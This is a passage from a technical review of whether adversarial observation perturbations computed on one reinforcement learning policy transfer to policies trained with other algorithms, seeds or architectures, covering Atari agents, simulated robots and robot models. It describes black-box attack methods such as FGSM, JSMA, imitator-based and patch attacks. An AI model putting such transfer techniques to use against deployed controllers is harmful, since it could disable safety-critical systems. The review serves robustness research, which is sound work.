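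An average over such different sources can hide large differences between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that perturbations from TRPO lower an A3C policy's Pong score to −10, while those from DQN lower it only to 10. The average of 0 describes neither result well. If transfer within a family is generally stronger, as in this example, the combined results for A3C and TRPO targets make transfer between families look stronger than it is. The direction of transfer may also matter. Xiong and colleagues later found, with simulated robots, that failures could carry over easily from one algorithm's policy to another's but rarely in the other direction.

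The small number of policies is another limit. Even when an algorithm has three policies for a game, one unusual policy is in four of the six source-target pairs, so it could considerably change the result for transfer across policies.

### The exception for l1 perturbations

Huang and colleagues found that, for most combinations of game and target algorithm, l1 perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were nearly as effective as white-box ones. At the same value of ε, l1 perturbations also did more harm than the other two kinds.

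At ε = 0.001, an l-infinity perturbation shifts all 28,224 values slightly, while an l1 perturbation can move about 28 of them across their whole range. The same l1 budget could turn about 56 mid-grey values fully black or white, because each has to move only half the range. If 28 changed values lay together in one frame, they would fill a patch of roughly five by six pixels, several times the size of the ball in Pong.

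The greater harm at equal ε is largely a result of how Huang and colleagues scaled the budgets. Suppose that the entries of the input gradient have an average absolute size of m, and that the 28 largest are ten times the average. By the linear approximation, the l-infinity perturbation raises the loss by about 28m, while the l1 perturbation raises it by up to 280m. The two would be equal only if every entry had the same size. The l1 perturbation is also much larger by other measures. Moving 28 values across their whole range gives a Euclidean length of about 5.3, while the l2 limit at the same ε allows only 0.168. (The linear approximation is least reliable for changes this large, so 280m is only a rough guide.)

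The scaling alone doesn't explain why the harm carries over between algorithms. The policies may share these weaknesses, perhaps because any policy that has learned Pong responds to a false ball as if it were real. But the return may instead have reached its floor, which would hide any difference between the sources. This is more likely with l1 perturbations than with the others, because they do the most harm at any ε.

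The right noise control would also be different. Kos and Song added a little noise to every pixel, which reasonably matches an l-infinity perturbation. To match an l1 perturbation, an experimenter would pick about 28 values at random and turn them black or white. A few randomly placed bright specks might confuse a policy that tracks a small bright ball. If they did, perturbations from any source would seem to transfer well, and the l1 result would be little evidence of what the algorithms have in common.

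### A test on shared experience

Behzadan and Munir tested transfer as a step towards misleading a DQN policy while it was still learning. They used a Python version of Pong with a simple computer opponent, not the Atari original. The network took four stacked frames of 80 by 80 pixels as input and chose between moving up, moving down and standing still. After about 1.5 million training iterations, or 16 hours, it won 51% of the time on average. Two weeks of training raised this to more than 80%.

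The experiments used FGSM and JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, to compute perturbations. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced JSMA, which uses the network's derivatives to find the few input values that most favour a chosen output over the others, then changes those values until the network gives that output. Like an l1 perturbation, JSMA makes a few large changes, whereas FGSM in its original form makes many small ones.

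At regular points in training, Behzadan and Munir drew 100 random observations from the replay memory and perturbed them to try to make the network choose a different action. JSMA succeeded every time. With both methods, more than 70% of the perturbations also affected the second network, which had a similar architecture. Most perturbations thus also worked on a network with different weights, whether they made many small changes or a few large ones.

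This was an easier test than transfer between independent training runs because both networks had learned from the same stored games. The test observations also came from this shared memory, so both networks may have trained on them. Two networks are more likely to choose the same action on observations from training than on new ones, and when they do, a perturbation that pushes the source away from that action is more likely to work on the target too.

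The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without a noise control. Lin and colleagues point out that a trained Pong policy has little preference between actions when the ball is far from the paddle. Randomly drawn observations will include many such moments, when even a slight disturbance could change the action. Some of the networks were also at an early stage of training and may not yet have formed strong preferences. Random perturbations of the same size might have affected 10% of the observations or 50%, and the 70% would mean something different in each case. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of about nine percentage points either way for a share of 70% among 100 observations.

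In a further experiment, Behzadan and Munir measured rewards while the target policy was still training. They trained a replica on the target's observations and used JSMA to find changes that would make the replica choose losing moves. They then showed the changed observations to the target as it learned. The target's rewards soon fell below those of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. This suggests that transferred perturbations can reduce rewards, but the target was also learning from the perturbed observations, so the experiment can't separate the immediate effect of bad moves from the effect of bad training.

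In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir repeat the 70% figure but describe the source as a DQN policy trained in the same environment with the target's known reward function. Readers could easily take this to mean a separate training run with its own games. In their original account, however, the two networks shared one replay memory, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate of transfer between independently trained policies.

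## How much does transfer depend on the random seed of the training run?

Perturbations transfer even between policies that each learned from their own games, which is a harder test than Behzadan and Munir's, where both networks learned from the same stored games. In five simulated tasks, perturbations with budgets of 0.005 or more did about as much harm to a policy from another seed as white-box perturbations did. The seed probably matters more at smaller budgets. Huang and colleagues, who tested budgets as small as 0.001, found that perturbations from another training run did less harm than white-box ones. Hardly anyone has measured how much transfer varies between pairs of seeds.

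### How much of the white-box effect survives a new seed

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for five tasks from different random seeds. They used DQN for the Atari games Pong and Enduro and for TORCS, a driving simulator. For two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one network to output a continuous action and another to estimate how good that action is. They computed FGSM perturbations on one policy and applied them to the observations of another. In the published version, which has the same title, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) give the returns:

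| Task | Budget | No perturbation | White-box | Transferred | Transferred harm / white-box harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −14 | 1.00 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | 1.00 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 0.93 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 0.93 |
| TORCS | 0.10 | 571 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 1.27 |
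| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 0.98 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 0.99 |

The ratios in the last column aren't corrected for the harm that noise alone would do, because Pan and colleagues report a random control only for TORCS. They drew a random perturbation and applied it to every frame after the tenth or the sixtieth. The car then scored between 582 and 604, slightly more than with no perturbation, so correcting for noise leaves the TORCS ratios at 0.93 and 0.98. Noise could matter more for the robots. The standard observation has 17 numbers for HalfCheetah and 11 for Hopper, so in the linear model an aligned perturbation is only about four times as strong as noise for HalfCheetah and three times for Hopper.

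The white-box perturbation had already done nearly all the harm it could, so most of these ratios are close to 1 and hide differences between sources. In Pong, Enduro and TORCS, doubling the budget did not lower the white-box return. In Hopper, Pan and colleagues tried four kinds of perturbation at two budgets, and all eight returns were between 1,687 and 1,844.

HalfCheetah at 0.005 is the one clear case where the white-box return still had far to fall. There, the transferred perturbation did more harm than the white-box one. This is possible, since FGSM doesn't minimise the return, but chance is just as good an explanation because the table has a single return per condition and no measure of spread. (The robots' unperturbed scores also match the 2019 figures for whole episodes of 1,000 steps, although the 2022 table describes them as scores for the first 500 frames. The perturbed returns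 probably cover whole episodes as well, because one of the other perturbations left HalfCheetah at 8,264.)

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. The smallest budget in the table, 0.005, is five times the 0.001 at which many of their white-box perturbations halved the return. Perturbations may transfer only partly between seeds at 0.001 and still ruin a policy's performance at 0.005. An experimenter would have to test budgets between these two to measure how much less effective a perturbation is against a policy trained from a new seed.

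The source and target in the table may also differ in network layout. Xiao and colleagues ran the transfer test twice, once with the same layout for both and once with different layouts. The 2022 table has only one column for transferred FGSM and doesn't specify the layout. If a different layout weakens transfer, the ratios for a change of seed alone would be at least as high as those in the table, apart from chance variation.

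Another result on TORCS is evidence that perturbations do transfer less well when they are computed on a policy from a different training run. Xiao and colleagues trained other networks to imitate the target's action values, then computed perturbations on these imitators. These perturbations did more harm than those computed on separately trained policies, even when the imitator had a different architecture from the target and the separately trained policy had the same one. A network trained to copy a policy apparently shares more of its weaknesses than a second policy trained for the same task.

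### One step or many

Inkawhich and colleagues tested transfer between training runs with DQN and PPO on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. For each target agent, they used a second agent trained in the same way as the source of the perturbations. They perturbed every observation and averaged the target's score over ten episodes at each of five limits on the perturbation's size, measured by either the l-infinity or the l2 norm. All their agents had trained with random noise on the screen, so noise alone is unlikely to explain much of the drop in the target's score.

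Inkawhich and colleagues used a separately trained agent with the target's algorithm and layout as an upper bound for sources that had less access to the game. Its perturbations were effective against both DQN and PPO targets. The comparison did not include white-box perturbations, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated from the results. They also trained imitators on the target's chosen actions. These did about as much harm as the separately trained agents in all four games, even though they had a smaller network than the targets.

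Maps of which parts of a Seaquest screen most affected each network's output looked very similar for the target and the separately trained agent. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that agents from separate training runs can learn to rely on the same objects on the screen.

The more surprising result concerns how the source computes the perturbation. Inkawhich and colleagues compared one-step FGSM with a momentum-based iterative method, which takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. The method keeps a running direction g and updates it as follows:

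g_new = μ · g_old + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

Here, μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep, and dividing by the l1 norm gives every new gradient the same weight. Under an l-infinity limit, the observation then moves a small step along the sign of g_new. An iterative method can account for curvature in the source policy's loss, which a single step ignores. The momentum term is meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the source policy too closely.

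The iterative method transferred no better than one-step FGSM. Inkawhich and colleagues conjecture that repeated steps move the perturbation to a local maximum of the source policy's loss that the target policy doesn't share. They think this is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because agents that collect their own data are more likely to develop differently shaped decision surfaces, even when trained with the same objective.

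The conjecture is compatible with the similar Seaquest maps. Two agents may both rely on the submarine's position, yet brightening a pixel beside it may raise the score one agent gives a move and lower the score the other gives it. A single-step attack uses only the source policy's gradient at the original observation, while the later steps of an iterative attack depend increasingly on details that may be specific to one training run.

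However, the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The iterative method may have had no advantage even on the source. It may have raised the source's loss after the target's action had changed, which would do no further harm at that step. At the larger budgets, both methods may have driven the target close to its lowest score. A direct test would measure the white-box return and the transferred return after each iteration. If the conjecture is right, further steps should keep lowering the white-box return while the transferred return levels off or recovers.

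### Recorded behaviour from another training run

A second training run may be useful even to someone who has only recordings of its behaviour. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four simulated tasks in which a policy steers a car or a drone. The policies were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that also penalises safety violations. The paper measures harm by safety cost, which is roughly the number of steps at which the vehicle crosses a boundary or goes too fast in an episode of up to 300 steps.

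The researchers used 20 recorded episodes from one policy, the donor, to help train a source policy. They then computed perturbations with this source and applied them to the observations of a separately trained target. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with 20 episodes recorded from the target. The donor supplied only recorded behaviour, and the researchers computed no gradients on its network.

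Fan and colleagues tested 11 donor-target pairs of independently trained policies at three budgets each, for a total of 33 comparisons. The median ratio of the harm caused using the donor's recordings to the harm caused using the target's own was 1.03. In the CarCircle task, the costs reached with the two sets of recordings differed by at most 12.5 across 12 comparisons. The perturbations in the main experiment on that task raised the cost to between 81 and 125, depending on the budget. Fan and colleagues conclude that the recordings carry more information about the task than about the policy that produced them.

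The figure of 1.03 compares the harm done by two sets of perturbations, both computed on a source other than the target, so it is not a transfer ratio. It could be close to 1 even if both sets had lost half of the white-box effect, or if neither did more harm than random perturbations. The second case was a real possibility here, because perturbations based on the target's own recordings did more harm than random ones in only 19 of the 33 comparisons, and those based on the donor's did so in 25.

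Some results also differ greatly from the median. In the CarRun task, where violations are rare, the method failed with the targets' own recordings. At a budget of 0.10, the cost for one target was 4.9 with its own recordings and 102.4 with the donor's. For another target, the cost was 0.0 with its own recordings and 129.8 with the donor's. The two policies swapped roles as donor and target between these tests, so each policy's recordings seem to have worked against the other policy but not against the policy that produced them. Chance in training the source may explain this better than the quality of the recordings. In the DroneRun task, one pair failed in one direction.

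Fan and colleagues then tested transfer across training procedures by using recordings from ordinary policies against targets trained to resist perturbations. Some targets had been exposed to perturbations during training, and others had been trained with a penalty on changes in the policy's output. The recorded perturbations did more harm than random ones in 40 of 54 comparisons (74%), about the same share as the 25 of 33 between ordinary policies. For three of the nine targets trained under perturbation, the ordinary policies' recordings did more harm than the target's own at every budget. All these targets were variants of PPO-Lagrangian, so the test doesn't cover other algorithm families.

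A test on a small wheeled robot comes closer to measuring a transfer ratio, because it includes both white-box and random perturbations. The researchers measured the percentage of a 300-step drive in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or was no longer driving because it had left the track. Random perturbations gave 8.0%. A method that pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its usual value gave 83.9% when they computed the perturbation on the target and 34.7% when they computed it on the source. Subtracting the random 8.0% from both gives a transfer ratio of 0.35. The researchers' own method, which aims for states that look unsafe, gave 81.9% and 65.2%, for a ratio of 0.77.

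These ratios are well below most of those in Pan and colleagues' table, at least for the method that only tries to change the action. In the simulations, that method took 100 small steps and the other took 25. If the robot tests used the same settings, the lower ratio would fit the conjecture that repeated steps make a perturbation more specific to its source, although the two methods also have different aims. Each white-box result comes from only five drives, and the transferred ones come from 10 and 19. The two policies also differed in more than their seed, because the source had learned its safety penalty from recordings, while the target had trained on the actual speed limit.

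### How much the result varies between seeds

There is little evidence on how much transfer varies between pairs of seeds. Pan and colleagues give one return per condition, and Inkawhich and colleagues average over episodes, not over training runs. Of the transfer results in this section, only those of Fan and colleagues give some idea of the variation, and those results concern recordings.

Some recent studies report a standard deviation over seeds, but not for transfer. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) perturbed the camera images of simulated robots and averaged the results over ten random seeds. On one running task, an iterative white-box method cut the return from 859 to 151, with a standard deviation of 50. They tested every perturbation on the policy it targeted, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much transfer between policies varies.

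*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) comes closer, with a matrix that shows the result for each pair of training runs. In each run, an agent learned a task while one or three adversaries learned to disrupt it. When tested against adversaries from other seeds, agents trained with three adversaries were robust, but agents trained with one were not. This suggests that adversaries from different runs can learn such different disruptions that an agent able to cope with the adversary from its own run fails against another. However, these adversaries did not perturb observations, and each matrix entry for the agents with three adversaries is an average over three, which hides some of the variation.

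The target's robustness can also depend on its seed. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a PPO-based method that trains several agents to find their way across a grid. Under perturbed observations, the average success rates were almost identical, at 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but the rates in the worst test condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Perturbations from the same source could therefore appear to transfer well or badly depending on the target's seed.

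Studies in neighbouring fields often fail to examine this variation too. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs or of variance in 38 of 66 papers, and a full analysis in only 22. Training with more seeds is not enough if researchers then choose which ones to report. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much individual Atari agents vary, warns that this selection can bias a comparison without the researchers noticing. In a transfer study, the same bias would arise from training five source policies and reporting only the one whose perturbations did the most harm.

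## Do policies with different architectures share the same weak directions?

Researchers have studied transfer between policies with different architectures much less than transfer between training runs that differ only in their seed. The most direct test is part of Korkmaz's 2022 study of Atari policies. One fixed perturbation, computed on one network at a single moment of play, drove four versions of a Pong policy to the worst possible score. But the four versions are closely related, and a perturbation computed in a different game harmed them almost as much. The study is good evidence that a policy can have one weak direction that works at nearly every moment of a game, but much weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference.

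### What makes a direction weak

A high-sensitivity direction, in brief, is a fixed vector v. Adding a small multiple of it, εv, to every observation sharply lowers the return, while adding a random vector of the same length does not. Korkmaz uses a linear policy to show why one vector might be enough. Suppose the policy gives each action a the score wₐ · x and takes the action with the highest score. Let b be an action that earns nothing in many of the states where points are at stake. Shifting the observation by εw_b raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖². If the weights of the other actions point in sufficiently different directions, their scores rise by at most a fraction α of that. When b trails the best action by less than d, it therefore comes out on top as soon as

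ε > d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²)

This condition doesn't depend on the observation x, so the same shift makes the policy choose b in all of those states. A random vector with the same length as w_b changes each score by only about ‖wₐ‖‖w_b‖/√n, where √n is 168 for an Atari observation.

In a second linear policy with weights w′, the same shift changes the score of action a by ε w′ₐ · w_b. The shift also harms this policy if w_b has a larger dot product with its weights for a bad action than with its weights for the good one. This can happen even if the two policies have different weakest directions. In a deep network, the input gradient changes from one observation to the next, so only an experiment can show whether a single direction still works.

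### From one observation to a whole episode

Korkmaz's procedure has four steps:

1. Let the source policy play an episode, and pick one of its observations at random.
2. Find a very small change to that observation that makes the source choose a different action.
3. Keep the direction of the change and rescale it to a fixed Euclidean length κ.
4. Add the result to every observation of another episode, and record the score.

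The episode in step 4 can come from the same policy, another policy for the same game, or a policy for a different game. Korkmaz set κ so that Gaussian noise of the same length had no significant effect, but did not report the value of κ.

For step 2, Korkmaz used two methods. The Carlini-Wagner method minimises c · J(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂², where J is low when the action has changed and c sets the weight of J relative to the size of the perturbation. The elastic-net method adds an l1 penalty, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. *FLARE* (2023), which describes a way to fingerprint trained agents, notes that perturbations that maximise the loss transfer more often than those that only just change the output. Minimum-distance methods like these two produce the second kind, but rescaling to κ may remove part of the disadvantage by pushing the observation further past the point where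 the source policy's action changes.

Korkmaz trained the policies with double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation by using one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value. The table gives the impact, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible score).

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
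| New direction at every observation, elastic-net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| New direction at every observation, Carlini-Wagner | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.0 |
| One direction from the same game, elastic-net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.0 |
| One direction from the same game, Carlini-Wagner | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.0 |
| One direction from another game, elastic-net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
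| One direction from another game, Carlini-Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

In five of the six games, one fixed direction from the elastic-net method did at least as much harm as a new direction computed for each observation. A fixed direction from the Carlini-Wagner method did less harm than new ones in four of the six games, and in BankHeist and JamesBond it did little or no more harm than noise. A change spread thinly over the screen may depend more on the exact observation than one concentrated on a few pixels.

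Korkmaz also recorded which actions the policies switched to. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changes were to the same action, and the climber got stuck in a position it could have left with almost any other action. This is roughly what the linear example predicts. In TimePilot, the most common new action accounted for only 19% of the changes.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also found that perturbations that don't depend on the observation cut the performance of three different agents by up to 100% in three Atari games, even when no input value could change by more than 0.01. This supports the idea that one direction can work across many observations. It isn't evidence that different networks share that direction, because testing that would require computing the direction on one network and applying it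 to another.

### Four versions of a Pong policy

Korkmaz's architecture test in Pong took perturbations from a double DQN policy with a dueling network and prioritised replay. It applied them to policies with both of these additions, one of them or neither.

| Target | Gaussian noise | Direction from Pong | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| With prioritised replay | 0.075 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
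| With dueling | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.966 |
| With both | 0.041 | 1.0 | 0.981 |

Only dueling changes the network's architecture. Prioritised replay keeps the same layers but changes how training samples from the replay memory, more often choosing samples that the network predicted badly. The test therefore compares two architectures, each trained in two ways. The target with only prioritised replay differs from the source in architecture, the target with only dueling differs in training, and plain double DQN differs in both.

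Dueling itself is a modest change. An ordinary DQN network computes all its action values in one final stage. A dueling network keeps the same convolutional layers but splits after them into two branches. One estimates V(x), how good the situation is overall, and the other estimates A(x, a), how much better or worse each action is than the rest. The network then combines them:

Q(x, a) = V(x) + A(x, a) − average of A(x, b) over all actions b

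The first and last terms are the same for every action, so they cancel when the policy compares two actions:

Q(x, b) − Q(x, a) = A(x, b) − A(x, a)

A perturbation that changes only V(x) can't change the action. The softmax loss also depends only on differences between action values, so the V branch contributes nothing to the loss's input gradient. Dueling can still affect which directions are weak, because training the V branch also changes the convolutional layers that both branches share. But it is a relatively small change of architecture, since most of the network between screen and action keeps the same structure.

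Where all four targets have an impact of 1.0, every policy got the worst possible score, so the results can't show whether dueling makes a difference. The impacts in the last column are slightly below 1, but they differ by at most 0.029, or about 1.2 points in Pong. Korkmaz gives no standard errors for this test, but a similar Pong result of 0.946 in the main experiments had a standard error of 0.017, so a gap of 0.029 could easily be chance. To rank the targets, an experimenter would have to reduce κ until the direction lowered each policy's score by about half the maximum possible loss.

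The last column also raises a more serious problem, because its source policy had learned a different game. Its weak direction can't reflect anything learned about Pong, yet it did almost as much harm as a direction from Pong. The four Pong policies may fail under any fixed pattern of this size and sparsity. Gaussian noise is a poor control for this because it spreads over the whole screen, while the elastic-net method concentrates its change on a few pixels. A better control would be a pattern with the same norm and sparsity, placed at random positions and held fixed for the episode. If that also gave an impact near 1.0, the test would provide little evidence about what the four networks have in common.

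Other results of Korkmaz's make this explanation plausible. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, changed the Pong screen in ways that didn't depend on any policy. Rotating it by three degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two, and blurring it lightly each had an impact of 0.99 or more. These changes may well be larger than κ, but they show that a Pong policy can lose completely even when the changes aren't designed to target its particular weaknesses.

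### Transfer to policies trained to resist perturbations

Korkmaz's 2022 study also tested whether directions from ordinary policies harm policies trained with SA-DDQN (state-adversarial double DQN). This is a change of training method, not of architecture. SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the double DQN loss. For an observation x where the policy prefers action a\*, the penalty is

max { largest value of Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, a\*), −c }

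where the largest value is taken over all the other actions a and all observations x′ close to x. The penalty is lowest when a\* stays ahead of every other action by at least c, however the observation changes within the permitted distance.

SA-DDQN's guarantee covers changes of up to 1/255 per input value, as Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, notes. The transfer test limits the Euclidean length instead, and the two limits allow very different perturbations. Shifting all 28,224 values by 1/255 gives a length of 0.66. A change of the same length confined to 100 values would shift each of them by 0.066, about 17 times the certified limit. Harm from a sparse perturbation therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee. (In the 2021 study, Korkmaz also found perturbations within the certified limit that changed the policy's action, so the protection isn't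 complete there either.)

The first two impact columns in the table are for SA-DDQN policies. The last two are for ordinary double DQN policies, with one direction from the same game.

| Game | SA-DDQN, noise | SA-DDQN, direction from an ordinary policy | Ordinary, elastic-net | Ordinary, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.961 | 0.649 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
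| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.118 |

The directions clearly transferred, because they did far more harm than noise in all three games. It is harder to tell how much protection SA-DDQN gave, because the 2022 paper doesn't state which method produced the directions for this test. Compared with the elastic-net results, SA-DDQN removed more than half the harm in RoadRunner and almost none in BankHeist. Compared with the Carlini-Wagner results, it helped less in RoadRunner, and in BankHeist the direction did more than six times as much harm to the SA-DDQN policy as to the ordinary one. In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz attributes the finding to the Carlini-Wagner method, which would make the elastic-net results the wrong comparison.

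The budgets may not match either. Korkmaz chose κ by its effect under noise, so a policy that tolerates more noise could have received a longer perturbation. Noise had similarly small effects on both kinds of policy, but this doesn't show that κ was the same. Readers can't rule out a difference without the value of κ for each test.

Calculating a transfer ratio would also require measuring the harm from a direction computed on the SA-DDQN policy itself. If that direction also had an impact of about 0.4 in RoadRunner, the ordinary policy's direction would have transferred almost fully to a target that is hard to harm. If it had an impact of 0.9, more than half of the effect would have been lost in transfer.

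Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of policy share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions", but Korkmaz's other studies suggest that this isn't literally true. In the 2021 study, Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how far the value of the policy's chosen action fell. The ordinary RoadRunner policy was most sensitive along several rows of the screen, in an area the player can't reach, while the SA-DDQN policy was most sensitive along one column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two policies had similar patterns of sensitivity near the fuel gauge, a few pixels apart. Perturbations also transferred better in BankHeist than in RoadRunner, which is consistent with this difference, but two games are far too few to establish a link. The smallest perturbations that changed an SA-DDQN policy's action also contained more broad, smooth patterns than those that changed an ordinary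 policy's action.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the input gradient at each observation over ten episodes, then found the single direction that best fits all the gradients. For SA-DDQN policies, this direction was concentrated in a few separate areas of the screen, far from the areas that mattered for ordinary policies.

These findings are compatible with transfer. If two policies' weakest directions are at right angles, a vector halfway between them still has 71% of its length along each, so it could seriously harm both policies. The 2022 test shows only that some directions harm both kinds of policy, not that their weakest directions coincide.

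The 2024 study also contains a measure that could compare architectures without using the return. Let G be the best-fitting direction for one set of observations, and G′ the one for another set. The feature correlation quotient is

(average of (g · G′)²) / (average of (g · G)²)

where g runs over the input gradients at the first set of observations. It is 1 if G′ fits those gradients as well as any direction can, and 0 if G′ is at right angles to all of them. Korkmaz used it to compare sets of observations for a single policy. With G′ from a second network instead, it would measure how much of one network's sensitivity lies along the other's main weak direction, and it wouldn't saturate when the score reaches its minimum.

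When Korkmaz compared two sets of unperturbed episodes played by the same policy, the quotient was 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, so a value of 0.45 between two Pong architectures would be close to the highest one could expect.

### Do the directions belong to the game or to the network?

Korkmaz's 2022 paper goes further and concludes that the weak directions are part of the learning environment and don't depend on the training algorithm or the architecture. On this account, Atari games contain subtle patterns that help predict which actions lead to reward, and any policy that learns from the games relies on them.

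The experiments varied the algorithm and architecture too little to show that policies with different algorithms or architectures share weak directions. Every policy was a variant of double DQN that learned action values from a replay memory, and the change of algorithm consisted of adding the SA-DDQN penalty. No policy learned action probabilities directly, as A3C and PPO policies do. The main experiments may have used the dueling architecture too, because the 2022 paper cites the work that introduced dueling networks as its source for double DQN.

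Transfer between games is the most striking evidence for Korkmaz's conclusion. In three of the six games, a direction from another game did about as much harm as one from the game itself, or more. Directions from RoadRunner harmed policies for other games, and directions from other games harmed the RoadRunner policy. Even for an SA-DDQN policy playing RoadRunner, a direction from CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.546, compared with 0.397 for one from RoadRunner.

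But this evidence doesn't show that the network is irrelevant, because the game changed but the network didn't. If a weak direction carries over from CrazyClimber to Pong, its cause must be something the two set-ups share. That could be the way the Atari emulator draws its screens or the way the experimenter shrinks and stacks them, but it could equally be the convolutional layers or the training algorithm.

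In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the 2022 study, Korkmaz reports that visual similarity between two games did not predict how much harm transferred between them. This result does not support the idea that a visible feature shared by the games causes the transfer. However, the similarity measure compares what image-recognition networks detect in two pictures and aims to match human judgement, so it could miss patterns that only a game-playing network uses.

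The method used to find the direction matters too. With the Carlini-Wagner method, directions from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Switching to the elastic-net method raised the impact in CrazyClimber from 0.036 to 0.993. If these directions reflect features that the games share, it is unclear why one method finds them and the other doesn't. Xiong and colleagues found very unequal transfer between policies for the same simulated robot. This also counts against the idea that weak directions depend on the environment alone, though they perturbed the robot's state and not its observation.

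Training can also remove a weakness that ordinary policies have. In Korkmaz's 2023 experiments on BankHeist, light blurring had an impact of 0.003 on an SA-DDQN policy, compared with 0.983 on an ordinary policy and 0.985 on a policy trained with RADIAL, another robust method. The game was the same, so the difference came from the training. The environment probably makes some weaknesses more likely, but training seems to influence which of them a policy ends up with.

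### Networks that differ more

Dueling and ordinary DQN networks are too similar for a fair test of how architecture affects transfer. No published experiments seem to directly measure transfer between convolutional, recurrent and transformer policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. A recurrent policy keeps a memory of earlier observations, so a perturbation could also harm it by corrupting that memory. A source policy without memory provides no gradient for this effect, so transfer might be weaker from policies without memory to recurrent ones than in the opposite direction.

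*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that an attack on a policy with an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, can quickly be adapted to a simpler feed-forward policy. It cites earlier research for this claim and leaves testing it to future work. Adapting an attack also differs from transfer, in which the perturbation stays the same.

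There is a little more evidence about differences in size. Perturbations computed on the small imitators that Inkawhich and colleagues trained did about as much harm as those computed on full-sized agents, so a smaller network can be a good source, at least if it has learned to copy the target's actions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because learning to copy the target could have offset a loss caused by using a smaller network.

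Studies that attack several architectures separately measure how robust each network is to perturbations made for it, not whether the networks share weak directions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, did this for four Go programs. They added one or two pointless stones to a position and searched, separately for each program, for placements that led to a clear mistake. Each network outputs an estimate of who is winning and a set of move probabilities. At the stricter of the study's two main thresholds, two added stones misled KataGo's estimate of the winner in 94% of games and Leela Zero's in 84%, but they misled KataGo's choice of move in 82% and Leela Zero's in 93%.

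So which of two networks is more robust can depend on which output is measured. This matters for comparing value-based policies with policies that output action probabilities. But comparing robustness doesn't show whether the programs share weaknesses, because two networks could each fail in 90% of games on entirely different positions. To measure transfer, Lan and colleagues would have had to test Leela Zero on the same altered positions that misled KataGo.

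*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tests the same perturbation on several large robot models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. A printed patch optimised on one model, OpenVLA-7B, almost completely disabled a fine-tuned relative of that model when placed in its view. The patch also transferred to four further variants, each fine-tuned separately. The paper describes transfer to entirely different models, such as π0, as the most challenging case, although its patches still did more harm there than earlier methods did.

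This pattern is what we would expect if networks with more in common share more weaknesses. It can't be attributed to architecture, though, because π0 differs from the source model in weights and training data as well as design, while the fine-tuned variants started from weights derived from the source model's. These models also learn largely from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, and a patch in the scene can change far more of the image than the perturbations in the Atari studies.

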